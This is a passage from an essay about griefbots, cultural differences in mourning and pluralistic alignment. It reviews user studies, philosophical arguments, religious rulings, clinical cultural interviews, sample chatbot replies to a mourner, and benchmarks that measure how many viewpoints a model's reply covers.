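It is harder to guess what they would tell B, because the bereaved person in Flathers and colleagues' study could still manage from day to day. The results therefore can't show whether a model that recognises normal grief would also notice when grief has stopped being normal.

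## Chatbots that speak as the dead

When a general-purpose chatbot tells the woman at the altar that her ritual is healthy, it comments on her relationship with her mother. A griefbot, which speaks as the dead person, would take her mother's part in that relationship.

A developer can make a griefbot by further training a language model on records such as the dead person's text messages, emails and voice recordings. A relative can also describe the person to an ordinary chatbot, paste in some typical phrases and ask it to answer in character. Either way, the model writes replies that seem likely from such a person. A griefbot therefore produces sentences that the woman's mother never said, whereas a photograph shows her mother on one particular day, a letter contains only what her mother wrote, and at the altar the woman talks without getting an answer in words. Some services instead play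 back answers that a person recorded before dying, which makes them closer to a letter.

### Two studies of users

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at the University of Colorado Boulder asked 16 bereaved people to try two bots over Zoom, for about 20 minutes each. They based the bots on each participant's description of the dead person's personality and way of speaking. One bot spoke as that person, and the other spoke about them in the third person. GPT-4 wrote the replies, and a researcher checked each one before pasting it into the chat, so participants waited 60 to 90 seconds for an answer.

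Participants generally preferred the bot that spoke as the dead person. One woman said it was giving her the closure she badly needed. In different places, the paper describes her as having lost a grandmother, her mother and a sister. Another participant found the bot "almost too real" and preferred the third-person version. Participants cared less about facts than about whether the words sounded right. One man lost interest after a greeting his stepfather would never have used.

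Some participants called the third-person bot "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as someone speaking about that grandparent. Switching a bot from first to third person may therefore fail to keep users at a safe distance.

Many participants worried about dependence, though more often for others than for themselves. One woman feared for her brother, who was still asking months after the death how their grandmother could have done this to him. She thought he might question a bot endlessly because no answer would be enough.

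For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for at least a month, two of them for two years. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so a rule covering only specialised griefbot companies would have missed most of the interviewees.

These users put a lot of work into their bots. One left out family matters that she thought her grandmother would want kept private. Another corrected her bot, telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." When one man's bot forgot things, he put it down to his uncle's age. Some users got relief from the conversations. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the bot, she felt that her grandmother was forgiving her, although she knew it wasn't real.

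In the most troubling case, a woman showed an old photograph to the bot of her grandmother. The bot replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. The woman didn't remember this and couldn't tell whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up. Another user said she would gradually forget her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that.

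Neither study can show how griefbots affect people in the long run, because neither measured grief or had a comparison group. The Colorado participants had all agreed in advance to try a bot, ten of the 16 had lost a grandparent, and only two had been bereaved for less than a year. Li and Lan recruited from online communities that discuss digital mourning and excluded anyone who had tried a griefbot and given up within a month. To find out whether using a griefbot for a year leaves people better or worse off, researchers would have to follow users alongside similar mourners without one, ideally choosing at random who gets access first.

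### Restoring old habits

In *Communing with the dead online*, the philosophers Krueger and Osler defend griefbots by pointing to the "habits of intimacy" a widow loses when her husband dies: telling him about her day, relying on him to calm her down and sharing an evening with him. They argue that a bot can restore part of each habit for some people.

Their main example is Roman Mazurenko, who died suddenly in 2015. His friend Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot from thousands of his messages. One user regularly complained to it about work, another asked it for advice, and Mazurenko's mother was grateful to have it.

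Two other philosophers, Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben, worry that people will use such bots to replace the dead. Krueger and Osler answer that the bots offer only "thin reciprocity", meaning that they respond but give back much less than a person would. Krueger and Osler also think users are playing a kind of make-believe and know that the dead person isn't there.

This is quite a good description of the woman who felt forgiven. It is harder to apply to a Colorado participant whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death. The participant thanked the bot for keeping the promise and asked it to come again. It isn't clear from the transcript whether she was pretending or thought that her grandmother had found a way to reach her.

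Krueger and Osler also count it as an advantage of bots that a user can talk to one anywhere and at any time, whereas a visit to a grave ends. The technology ethicist Nora Lindemann sees a danger in much the same feature. Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?* (2026) quotes her concern that users won't need to adjust to a world without the person who died. Both effects are plausible and may well occur in different people.

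### Griefbots in therapy

A therapist could limit some of these risks. Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy*, discuss the empty-chair exercise, in which a patient speaks to the dead person as though they were in the room and then answers from that person's point of view. Shear's therapy for prolonged grief disorder includes a similar conversation. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that an avatar could answer instead, which might make the exercise more vivid. They also suggest that building the avatar could be a form of art therapy, because the patient has to decide how she wants to remember the person.

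They consider five objections: that avatars could make grief unhealthy, deceive patients, become addictive or violate the rights of the dead, and that a therapist disguised by a deepfake could do the same job more safely. They find none decisive, since a therapist can choose suitable patients and stop if things go badly. But they don't think today's avatars are ready for clinical use and call for research on whether avatars work.

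Their reply to the first objection is only partly convincing. They say that doctors accept antidepressants, which also alter natural emotional responses, because the drugs are effective. But in Shear's largest trial, the antidepressant citalopram did no better than placebo against grief. The comparison therefore gives more reason to test the chatbots in trials than to expect those trials to succeed.

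An avatar would also change the exercise by having a language model supply the mother's side of the conversation. The patient normally supplies both sides, and working out what her mother would have said may be what helps her. The model may also say something dreadful. Christi Angel, a practising Christian, was distressed when a bot of her dead partner told her that he was "in hell".

Therapists already avoid using imagined conversations with some patients, including those whose religious convictions rule out a purely symbolic conversation with the dead. Hatherley and colleagues would extend this caution to avatars. It could apply to the woman at the altar if she believes that her mother really hears her. Although she is used to talking to the dead, treatment with an avatar might suit her less than it would suit her partner.

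### Invented memories

According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), the philosopher Helena Ward named the problem of the scarf "mnemonic distortion" in November 2026. She uses the term for cases where a bot's false statements about a dead person become part of how the user remembers that person.

Ward compares a griefbot to a biography of an author the reader already knows well. Much of the book matches what the reader knows, so she believes the rest, although some of it is invented and she can't tell from the text which parts. A griefbot may likewise repeat something the dead person wrote, guess at their views or make up an event, all in the same familiar voice. Users who only want to feel close to the person can still be misled, because the bot makes new claims about that person anyway.

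Ward accepts that human memory is unreliable, and that a brother's version of a childhood holiday can also change how his sister remembers it. But the brother was there, and his sister can question him or ask someone else. Ward also thinks the risk depends on the chatbot's design. A developer could, for example, mark which statements come from the dead person's own messages.

Her argument raises a doubt about the Mazurenko case. Mazurenko's mother said she was getting to know her son better through the bot, and Krueger and Osler treat this as a benefit. But if the model invented some of the opinions she read, some of what she learned was not about her son.

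There is still little evidence that this happens. The woman with the photograph noticed that something was wrong, so she doubted a memory rather than forming a false one. But a user who had come to believe in the scarf would have had nothing odd to report, so interviews are a poor way to find such cases. The Colorado results give some reason for concern, because participants asked about things they didn't know and judged the answers mainly by whether they felt right. Researchers could test Ward's claim by having people write down what they remember before they use a bot, then checking later whether their memories include details from its replies.

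### What a company may do

*Never say goodbye* (Paumen and Gabriels, 2026) examined the websites of six griefbot services and documentaries about the technology. It found that both presented grief as a technical problem that AI could ease or cure, and relied on existing psychological ideas about normal grief. The study covered how these products are presented, not how mourners use them, but a theory of grief can also be built into the design. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that therapists could phase out conversations with an avatar over time as a "soft goodbye". This may be good treatment for some patients, but a company that did it to every user would be enforcing the letting-go view, while a company whose bot sent a message every morning would be pushing users to keep the bond.

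Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, accept that keeping up a relationship with the dead isn't inherently unhealthy, but argue that this doesn't settle what a company may do. Besides the mourner and the dead person, a commercial griefbot involves a provider that decides what the bot can say, keeps the data and sets the subscription terms. The provider can also change the model, which may make the simulated person sound different.

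They examined the public documents of 93 products, including pet memorials and general tools for imitating people. For 82 products, they found little information about consent or about who had authority to create the imitation. Information about how anyone could object was also scarce for 82, and information about deleting or exporting the data was scarce for 77. The companies may have better procedures that they don't publish. The searches were mostly in English, so the figures don't describe the market in China, where Li and Lan found their users.

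Suppose C's brother uses the family's old messages to make a chatbot of their mother, and it starts telling C to light the incense. C never gave permission, although some of the messages were hers. Shi and DiFranzo would let relatives like C ask for a review, a correction or the removal of particular material, without giving each of them a veto. This seems sensible, though someone would still have to decide when C and her brother disagree.

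### What the three positions imply

Neither diagnostic manual lists using a griefbot as a symptom, and a clinician would ask the same questions about a griefbot as about an altar. If B (impaired) spent every night with a bot of her mother, the clinician would also want to know whether it was helping her avoid facing the death. Shear's patients have their imagined conversation late in treatment and with a therapist's help. Someone who opens a griefbot alone the week after a funeral has had neither the treatment nor the help, so the therapy's success is little evidence that griefbots help.

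Continuing-bonds research supports the view that a person isn't ill merely because she keeps up a relationship with the dead, and it would be odd to make an exception for people who do so through a bot. But the research doesn't show that the bot is good for them. Researchers and critics also disagree about what sort of bond a bot sustains. In SevenPonds' *Will AI “Deadbots” Change How We Grieve?*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman describes healthy grieving as a move from dealing with a person to dealing with an inner picture of them, and supporters think griefbots could ease this move. Charley Burlock argued in The Atlantic in February 2026 that griefbots instead offer the fantasy of an external relationship. Bots may also replace some of the conversations through which mourners build what Tony Walter calls a "durable biography" of the dead, since someone who asks a bot about her grandmother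 may not ask her aunt.

In a family that venerates its ancestors, people may care more about whether anyone had the right to speak for a dead mother than about how the bot affects her grieving daughter. If the mother is still a member of the family, a bot that makes up her opinions could wrong her as well as mislead her daughter. The bot also does nothing for the mother, since it doesn't offer her food or incense.

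But some traditions let the living speak for the dead. At early Chinese sacrifices, a young relative, often a grandson, sat in the ancestor's place and ate the offerings. In northern Japan, a few mediums called *itako* still speak as the dead to visiting relatives. In both cases, people recognise who may do this and on what occasions. A community could conceivably give a griefbot a similar role. A 2026 conference paper, *Speaking for the Dead*, examines griefbots that address gatherings in public or ritual settings, and compares them with ancient texts written in the names of dead people.

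### Religious authorities

Religious authorities have given guidance on related uses of AI. A programmer asked Dar Al-Ifta, Egypt's official body for religious rulings, whether he could make a video showing a client and the client's dead father together in a situation the client would describe. Its ruling, *Creating an AI-generated video of a deceased person*, answered that it depends on the use and purpose. Adam Lobo TV's *Mufti* reports a stricter ruling from the mufti of Malaysia's Federal Territory, who prohibited AI images of the dead unless there is a valid reason. Neither ruling was about a bot that holds a conversation, which raises the further problem of attributing words to the dead that they never said.

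An essay from Religion News Service makes a Buddhist argument about griefbots. It cites a fourteenth-century text that advises letting go of pleasant things because they have no more substance than a rainbow. The essay warns that a griefbot may comfort people for a while but strengthen their attachment to an illusion, and may also weaken their memories of the person who died.

Someone with this objection to griefbots can still accept other machines in rituals for the dead. Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, mentions solar-powered lamps that recite a mantra at gravestones and phone apps for making offerings to ancestors. These devices help the living do their part, whereas a griefbot takes the part of the dead. A Confucian might dislike both, because Confucius thought it important to take part in a sacrifice in person.

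Very little is known about what families with household altars think of griefbots. Li and Lan planned to ask their interviewees about older people who might say that the dead should rest in peace, but they don't report the answers. Their participants had also chosen to use griefbots. Researchers could ask people who keep an altar and have never tried a griefbot.

### Keeping the altar and refusing the bot

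The woman could keep her altar and refuse a griefbot of her mother without being inconsistent. At the altar she doesn't have to make up what her mother would say, and no company can change her mother's personality or close her account. She may also have a duty to offer her mother incense, while nobody has a duty to make a chatbot of a dead parent.

People without an altar can take the same position. In The Common Reader's *My Mother the Griefbot*, an essayist says she intends to keep talking to her husband if he dies first. She doesn't need to turn him into a bot, because she already knows how he would answer most questions and can imagine the rest.

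Some arguments against griefbots also apply to the altar. If the woman's partner objects to griefbots because he thinks talking to the dead is always unhealthy, he has to object to the altar too. If she defends the altar only because it comforts her, she has no grounds for condemning a griefbot that comforts someone else, unless it does some harm that the altar doesn't.

C (unwilling) might make the opposite choice. She no longer believes in the rite, but she might enjoy a bot that tells her mother's jokes, because she would see it as just a game. Her brother might think using the bot is worse than not lighting the incense.

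## How a model should answer a mourner

The woman's partner, her brother and a psychiatrist might each claim to know what healthy mourning looks like. When she asks a chatbot whether something is wrong with her, the reply will follow somebody's standard, and the chatbot's developer can choose among at least five policies. The table shows what a model would probably tell her under each policy once she has described her situation.

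| Policy | A (well) | B (impaired) | C (unwilling) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apply the clinical criteria to everyone | She has no disorder | She should have an assessment | She has no disorder |
| Give culturally neutral advice | Grieve in your own way | Grieve in your own way | Grieve in your own way |
| Follow the norms of her apparent culture | Vietnamese families do this | Vietnamese families do this | A daughter should keep the rite |
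| Offer several views | Some people would continue, others would stop | Some would see an illness, others devotion | Some would side with her, others with her brother |
| Ask what the rite means to her, and attend to suffering and impairment | Nothing suggests a problem | She should have an assessment and can keep the altar | She can decide, and may want help talking to her brother |

### Where the policies fail

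The clinical criteria work well for B, and they classify C correctly but leave her alone with her brother. They can misclassify A if the model asks how strongly she still longs for her mother. Killikelly, Christen and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility, Acceptability and Clinical Utility*, report that some mourners seemed to honour the dead by reporting strong, lasting grief, because a low score could look like moving on. A might say she longs for her mother terribly and mean that she is a good daughter. Asking what she can no longer do is less likely to mislead the model.

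A model may also recognize too narrow a range of symptoms as signs of illness. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West* (2025) tested whether widely used models reproduce known cultural differences in the symptoms of depression. In English they mostly didn't. Using local languages helped a little, but the models still ranked symptoms in much the same order whatever culture the researchers specified. If B complained of headaches and exhaustion instead of sadness, such a model might not connect them with her mother's death.

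Even advice that sounds neutral assumes a view of mourning. "Grieve in whatever way feels right" treats mourning as a matter of personal feeling, which C's brother would deny and A might too. A model that said this to B would also be implying that being unable to work is just another way to grieve.

If a model recommends a professional to A, she would reasonably take it to mean that her partner has a point, even if the model gives everyone that advice as a neutral precaution. Across their 19 situations, Flathers and colleagues found this advice in 95% of replies to patients and relatives, but in 66% of replies to clinicians describing the same cases. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because the model that judged the replies found such advice more often than human coders did. Most of the situations involved a disorder, so the advice was often sensible.

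To follow a user's apparent culture, a model must identify that culture and then use it well. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models conversations containing hints about the user's country, such as the name of a local shop, and asked them to read a temperature or a price from a picture. The models could name the country about 80% of the time with one hint and almost always with two. But they often answered in the wrong units unless the researchers told them to work out the user's background first.

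Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement because a country has a fixed standard for them, but it has none for mourning. So a model that did this task perfectly would still give C her brother's answer.

The guess may also be invisible to the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that stereotypical content changed models' internal representation of a user who had never stated an identity. When asked directly about the user, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Yet after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story in which the user attended a festival of their own culture, with Korean street food and K-pop. A woman who mentions incense could get advice based on an assumption she can't correct because she never sees it.

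Offering several views avoids much of this, but it can simply summarize the argument the woman is already having at home. For B, it also presents treatment as one opinion among several. Asking works better for all three versions, provided she answers and the model has a defensible idea of what counts as impairment.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer who wants a model to respect different views of grief must decide what that means in practice. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism.

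Under *Overton pluralism*, a model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A reply to A might give the case for letting go, the case for keeping a bond, and the view that the offering is a duty whatever its effect on her.

On this definition, an answer is reasonable if either there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or large parts of the population agree with it. The second condition is a problem here because many people think a mourner should recover within a year or two, so the partner's opinion qualifies even though researchers found little evidence for it. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. The model could then tell A that her partner's view is common but poorly supported.

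Under *steerable pluralism*, a model answers consistently with a chosen perspective. If A asks what a Buddhist monk would say about her offerings, the model should try to answer as a monk would, not as a therapist would. This works when the user knows which perspective she wants, but it works badly if somebody else chooses. C's brother might set up a family account with an instruction to answer according to tradition, and C would then hear her brother's opinion from the chatbot as well as from him. Sorensen et al. also warn that broad categories can hide differences among the people in them, as "Vietnamese" would for C and her brother.

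A model has *distributional pluralism* if, across many replies, it gives each answer as often as people in some reference population would. Suppose 70% would tell A to keep the altar and 30% would tell her to give it up. If ten women in her position sent the same message, the model would tell about three of them to give it up, purely by chance. This is a poor way to advise anyone, though it could be useful to a researcher simulating a survey. The definition also helps researchers notice when training has almost eliminated a minority's answer. Sorensen's group found some evidence that standard alignment methods reduce this kind of pluralism.

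*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of later research, adds the question of whether success should be defined by the judgments of the whole population, a country or a smaller group. It suggests more work on presenting the range of reasonable views *within* a group. Seeing that range might help C more than a description of mourning customs around the world. She already knows that her partner's family has no altar, but she may not know how many Vietnamese adults burn incense without telling their ancestors about their lives, or that by custom the eldest son is often responsible for burning it.

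Asking the woman what the rite means is closest to steerable pluralism, with her own account as the perspective the model follows. The model still needs a limit on how far it follows a mourner's account, because B might say that a good daughter ought to be unable to work.

### Relativism and its limits

*Toward Cultural Assessment of Grief and Grief-Related Psychopathology*, a proposal for a clinical interview about grief, opens with a story from Herodotus. The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks how much money they would want to eat their dead parents, and they refused at any price. He then asked the Kallatiai, who did eat their dead parents, how much they would want to burn theirs. They were horrified, and Herodotus concluded that custom is king of all.

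A relativist could draw two conclusions from such cases, which Wong (1998) separates in *Moral relativism*. The first is that there is no single true or most justified morality. The second is that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality, which would support following the norms of the user's culture. But the Greeks and the Kallatiai both thought they owed their dead parents proper treatment, though they disagreed about what it was.

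C is a hard case for a relativist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* discusses whether a dissident who challenges her society's fundamental standards is necessarily wrong. If those standards determine what is true for her, it is hard to see how she could be right. The entry also notes that people belong to several groups whose values may conflict, and that there is no objective way to tell which group counts. C belongs to a Vietnamese family, lives in Australia and has stopped believing in the rite. Choosing one of these as her real culture would already decide much of the argument with her brother.

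Pluralists also accept that reasonable people can live by conflicting values, but they set limits. Weinstock (1998) writes in *Moral pluralism* that there are rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. David Copp, whose theory the Stanford entry describes, thinks that all societies have much the same basic needs and that any justified moral code has to help meet people's needs for things like physical survival, self-respect and friendship. Wong has argued for a more permissive position, in which several moralities can be true but human nature and the need for cooperation rule others out.

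These are theories of morality, whereas whether B has a disorder is partly a medical question. But a woman who asks whether she should have moved on by now may also be asking what a daughter owes her mother. A pluralist can say that her family and her partner's family both have reasonable answers, and still deny that any custom could make it acceptable to let a grieving daughter starve.

The political philosopher John Rawls offers a way to look for common rules without first settling whose morality is true. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) argues that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and the meaning of life, and that only oppressive state power could keep them agreed on a single doctrine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, defenders of this approach think such disagreement arises from ordinary human reasoning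 under reasonably good conditions, so it need not come from prejudice or stupidity. Rawls hoped that people with different doctrines could accept the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons.

He developed the idea for a society's main institutions. A chatbot company isn't a state, and the woman can close the app, so the argument applies to grief advice only by analogy. Still, a developer, like a state, writes one set of rules for people who will never agree about the dead. Ideally, most of them could accept those rules without giving up their beliefs. A psychiatrist would want B to get help because she is impaired. Xunzi could want the same thing because he thought the living must return to ordinary life even while they still grieve.

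Rawls's argument also gives a reason to reject the supposedly neutral policy. He counted John Stuart Mill's ideal of individuality as a comprehensive doctrine, one that many citizens don't share. "Grieve in whatever way feels right to you" is close to that ideal, so a developer who offers it to everyone as common ground is favoring one contested view over others.

Most traditions might accept a short minimum standard. Whatever custom anyone cites, a model shouldn't ignore a user who is at risk of suicide, who can't feed or look after herself or the people who depend on her, or whose family is threatening her. This is still a moral position, and not everyone would agree with it. A family that expects a widow to withdraw for life might object to a chatbot asking whether she is safe. Rawls accepted that an overlapping consensus isn't always possible. But an unnecessary question seems to do little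 harm compared with never asking a widow who is in danger.

### Is functioning a neutral standard?

Beyond this minimum, the policy of asking relies on impairment, which is not always obvious. Sometimes everyone can recognise it, as with the mother whose grief keeps her from feeding her children.

In other cases, whether a mourner is functioning depends on what she is expected to do. Suppose a widow stays at home for months and turns down invitations because her community expects it. An employer might say she isn't functioning, while her relatives think she is doing exactly what a widow should. Another woman goes to work every day but can't bring herself to go near her mother's altar. Her employer would notice nothing, but her family might think she was failing at her most important duty. If she avoids the altar because it reminds her of the death, a clinician should be interested too. *Toward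 Cultural Assessment* notes that performing the prescribed rites can be part of fulfilling one's role. A checklist that covers only jobs and friendships would leave out those rites.

A model could instead ask what the woman wants or needs to do and can't. This is fairer than measuring everyone against a full-time job, but it isn't neutral either, because it puts her aims ahead of her family's. Grief can also change her aims. B finds life pointless, so she might truthfully say that she doesn't want to work. It helps to compare her with how she was before her mother died. If she used to enjoy her work and now can't imagine why anyone would bother, the change is worth asking about even if she no longer minds.

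A model that attends to impairment encodes the view that people should be able to look after themselves and that their own aims matter. These values aren't culture-free, but people with almost any belief about the dead can accept them. Nor do the values require a mourner to keep or end a bond with the person who died.

### How clinicians ask

Psychiatrists have some experience asking patients about their culture instead of guessing. The American Psychiatric Association introduced the Cultural Formulation Interview with DSM-5 in 2013. According to *EPA guidance on cultural competence training*, the interview has 16 questions and takes about 20 minutes. The clinician asks how the patient would describe the problem, what they think caused it, what has helped, and what help they want now.

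None of its original supplements dealt specifically with bereavement. Geert Smid and his colleagues searched the literature up to late 2017 and found only one clinical interview about culture and grief, which the psychiatrist Maurice Eisenbruch had designed for refugees. They then wrote their own. In Smid et al., in *Draft Supplementary Module to the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview (CFI)*, there are ten open questions, which cover:

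- how people in the patient's community arrange a funeral, who should attend, and which other rites matter;
- how they mourn afterwards, and whether there is a set period for it;
- when it is appropriate to talk about the dead;
- what it could mean to dream of a dead person, see them or talk to them, and what family and friends would think it meant;
- what happens after death, and whether the living and the dead can affect each other;
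- which practices have helped the patient, what other people have suggested, and what help the patient would find most useful.

The question about seeing or talking to the dead is a good example for a chatbot to follow. A clinician can ask it without endorsing the experience or treating it as a symptom, and patients can give their own answer, even if it differs from their family's.

Killikelly's team piloted the interview, which took 27 minutes on average, with 11 bereaved refugees and migrants and three clinicians. Seven of the 11 felt comfortable overall, and none reported feeling worse afterwards. Several became sad, though, and two clinicians had to break off or skip questions because a patient was too distressed. One patient found the question about life after death overwhelming. The clinicians sometimes couldn't tell whether a question was about the patient or the patient's culture.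 But after the interview, one clinician changed a patient's diagnosis from depression to prolonged grief disorder.

Killikelly and colleagues also describe interviews with eight therapists who treat grieving patients from many cultures. The therapists thought the questions helped them tell avoidance from a cultural norm, for example when a patient didn't want to talk about the dead. They also learned how each patient felt about the tradition, which a chatbot would need to find out from C.

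This is limited evidence for the grief interview, though there is more for the general one. *Culture hidden in plain sight* (Deshmukh, Lakhani and Paralikar, 2026) reviewed the experiences of 128 clinicians in nine countries. The interview helped them build relationships with patients, but many didn't recognise what patients said about family obligations or money as cultural, or didn't know how to use it in treatment. Miao's models had a similar problem with units of measurement. Asking a good question achieves little if the user's answer doesn't affect the model's next reply.

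Clinicians also often don't ask. Silvius, Antezana and Ghane (2024) report in *Symptom vs context* that when a large Dutch mental health service introduced the interview, staff used it in only 13.2% of intakes. A developer can more easily get a model to ask every time. But a chatbot shouldn't put ten questions to someone who asked one, and no clinician is present if a question upsets her. One or two questions about her own life would usually be enough.

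### What a model can truthfully say about the mother

Suppose the woman asks whether her mother hears her. The model has no grounds for saying "Yes, she hears every word," though it would be kind. Saying "No, she can't" would present one answer to a religious question as established fact.

If the mourner asks what scientists have found, the model should say that we have good reason to think hearing depends on a working brain, and no good scientific evidence that the dead receive messages. A sceptic can therefore object, with some force, that "nobody knows" is evasive. But many people who talk to the dead don't think their relatives hear with ears, and scientists haven't found a test that would settle whether any part of a person survives in some other way. So the model can say that it doesn't know, explain what evidence is missing, and ask what she believes. It can also tell her what Buddhists,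 Catholics or her own relatives are likely to believe, as long as it attributes those beliefs to them.

If a woman who talks to her dead mother hasn't asked whether her mother can hear her, the model has no reason to raise the question. It can mention "what you tell your mother in the mornings" without implying that her mother hears, as a neighbour of another religion might. "Your mother would be proud of you" needs more care. If the woman has described what her mother valued, the model can point to that. Otherwise it is making up an opinion for a dead person, as a griefbot does.

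The dead mother's apparent wishes may matter more than whether she can hear her daughter. *Toward Cultural Assessment* describes mourners who feel that a dead person is urging them to do something, and Cambodian survivors of the Khmer Rouge who take some dreams as a sign that a relative needs offerings. If a user says her mother wants incense, the model has nothing to correct. If she says her mother is telling her to stop taking her insulin, or is calling her to come and join her, the model should respond to the danger at once, without first trying to settle whether there is an afterlife.

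### Sample replies

Her opening message may mention only the altar and her partner's opinion. A reasonable first reply would be:

> Talking to your mother every morning doesn't mean something is wrong with you. Many people keep talking to a parent who has died, and you don't have to stop by any particular date. How are you managing with work, sleep and seeing people? And do you want to keep your time at the altar?

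The reply answers her question first. It then includes questions about her daily life, because her answer could reveal B, and about what she wants, because her answer could reveal C.

If she has already explained that she is well (A):

> Nothing you've told me suggests that something is wrong. You're working, sleeping and seeing your friends. Researchers haven't found good evidence that people should be over a death within a year or two, though your partner may have heard that. If you'd like him to understand, you could tell him what the mornings are for. I can help you find the words.

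This reply doesn't call the rite a coping method, because A never said it was one. It also doesn't send her to a therapist or encourage her to do more.

If she can't work and finds life pointless (B):

> I'm so sorry. The altar doesn't sound like the problem, but not being able to work and feeling that life is pointless two years on are good reasons to get help. This could be prolonged grief, depression or something else, and a doctor or psychologist can help you find out which. There are good treatments, and you shouldn't have to give up talking to your mother. Are you having any thoughts of killing yourself, or of dying to be with her? If you might act on them, please call 000 or Lifeline on 13 11 14 now.

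The numbers are Australian, so a model would need to give the right ones for wherever she is. The promise about the altar is fair, because Shear's therapy includes an imagined conversation with the dead person. *Ritual in Therapy for Prolonged Grief*, a review, reports ritual elements in other tested grief therapies too, and calls for research on how these relate to the rites patients grew up with. An individual therapist might still disapprove of the altar, and B would be right to say so or look for another therapist.

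If she no longer believes in the rite and her brother insists on it (C):

> You don't sound ill, and no longer believing in the rite doesn't mean you loved your mother any less. I can't tell you what you owe her, and people in your family may disagree about it. But whether you take part is your decision. Could your brother look after the altar himself, or is there some part you'd still like to do? And do you feel safe telling him no?

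This reply partly takes her side, and her brother could object to that. It leaves open whether she has a duty to her mother but rules out his forcing her to fulfil it. He can still try to persuade her, and the offerings can continue if he looks after the altar, as the reply suggests. A model that refused to say even this much would leave the decision to whoever in the family had the most power.

### Do the questions burden her?

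A grieving person may not want an interview. The best evidence that people don't mind such questions is *Patients’ and clinicians’ experiences of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* (Wallin, Dahlin and colleagues, 2020), in which 114 patients in Sweden rated the interview 8.3 out of 10 on average. Only half of those eligible responded, and they were already seeing a clinician, so the result may overstate how well someone typing a question on her phone would receive the interview. The first reply therefore includes an answer she can use even if she ignores both questions. If she has already told the model that she works, sleeps and sees her friends, it shouldn't ask about these again.

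### Does the model still stereotype her?

None of the sample replies mentions Vietnam. They use what the woman has said about her altar, her partner and her brother, so they would also suit a Mexican or Japanese woman who told the same story. This differs from the neutral policy because the model changes its reply according to what she says the rite means. If she answers that she owes her mother the incense, the next reply should address that duty and drop any suggestion that the altar is there to make her feel better.

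Leaving her ethnicity out of the reply doesn't remove it from the model's internal picture of her, as the festival story shows. Telling the model to infer the user's background before answering, which helped Miao's models, wouldn't be safe here either. That step led them to the right temperature unit, but with mourning it could make a model more confident in a stereotype. Telling the model to list what the user has said about her family and beliefs would probably be safer, though this would need testing.

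### Does acceptance miss illness?

A model that focuses on respecting a woman's altar could easily miss what is happening to her. Suppose 100 women send the same opening message and ten of them are in B's position. Reassuring all 100 would miss those ten. Referring all 100 to a professional would reach the ten but tell the other 90 that their mourning looks like an illness. If the model asks how they are managing and eight of the ten answer honestly, it can direct those eight to help without alarming the 90.

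Missing the two who don't answer is a real drawback, which the model could reduce by adding a sentence to its first reply about when to see a doctor, for example if she can't manage everyday life or feels that life isn't worth living. Asking about the altar suspiciously would probably make the problem worse. Many mourners already hide their bonds with the dead, as Hatherley and colleagues note, and a woman who feels judged for lighting incense has less reason to mention that she has stopped going to work.

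## How to test whether a model is pluralist about grief

A developer can instruct a model to ask about a mourner's life before judging how she mourns, but only a test will show whether it does. Three existing benchmarks come close to providing one, though none was designed for grief. OvertonBench and VITAL measure how many views a reply covers, and CCBENCH measures whether a model adapts to customs that a user only hints at.

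### Counting the views in a reply

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduce OvertonBench, which tests for Overton pluralism, in which a single reply gives all the reasonable answers to a question. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and chose 60 questions that people answer differently. Some are about political issues such as gun control, while others are closer to grief, such as whether there is life after death and whether children should look after their parents in old age.

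Each participant answered three questions. For each one, they wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the replies of eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to group people who agreed with one another, so they didn't have to decide in advance what the views were. A reply covers a view if the group that holds it rates the reply at least 4 on average. The reply's score for a question is the fraction of these views that it covers.

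On gun control, for example, the participants fell into six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied two of them, so it scored 2/6, or 0.33. Those two groups made up about 66% of the participants, so the model scored 0.66 on a second version of the measure, which weights each group by its size.

Across all 60 questions, the eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Even taken together, their replies to each question represented only about 69% of the views well. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how people would rate three newer models on the 15 political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) reports 0.44 for GPT-5.4 on an adjusted version of the benchmark, after telling it to give several perspectives. A model judged those replies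 too, so the figure can't be compared directly with the human scores.

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) collected 18,846 health situations and questions, of which 1,649 test coverage. Each situation in the coverage test comes with a list of relevant values. For "Abstain from vaccination", they are health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. A language model checks whether the reply expresses each value on the list. The best model covered 40.6% of the values. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) raised the best result to 44.3% by generating comments from six invented characters and combining them. Both papers tested models that are now old and mostly small.

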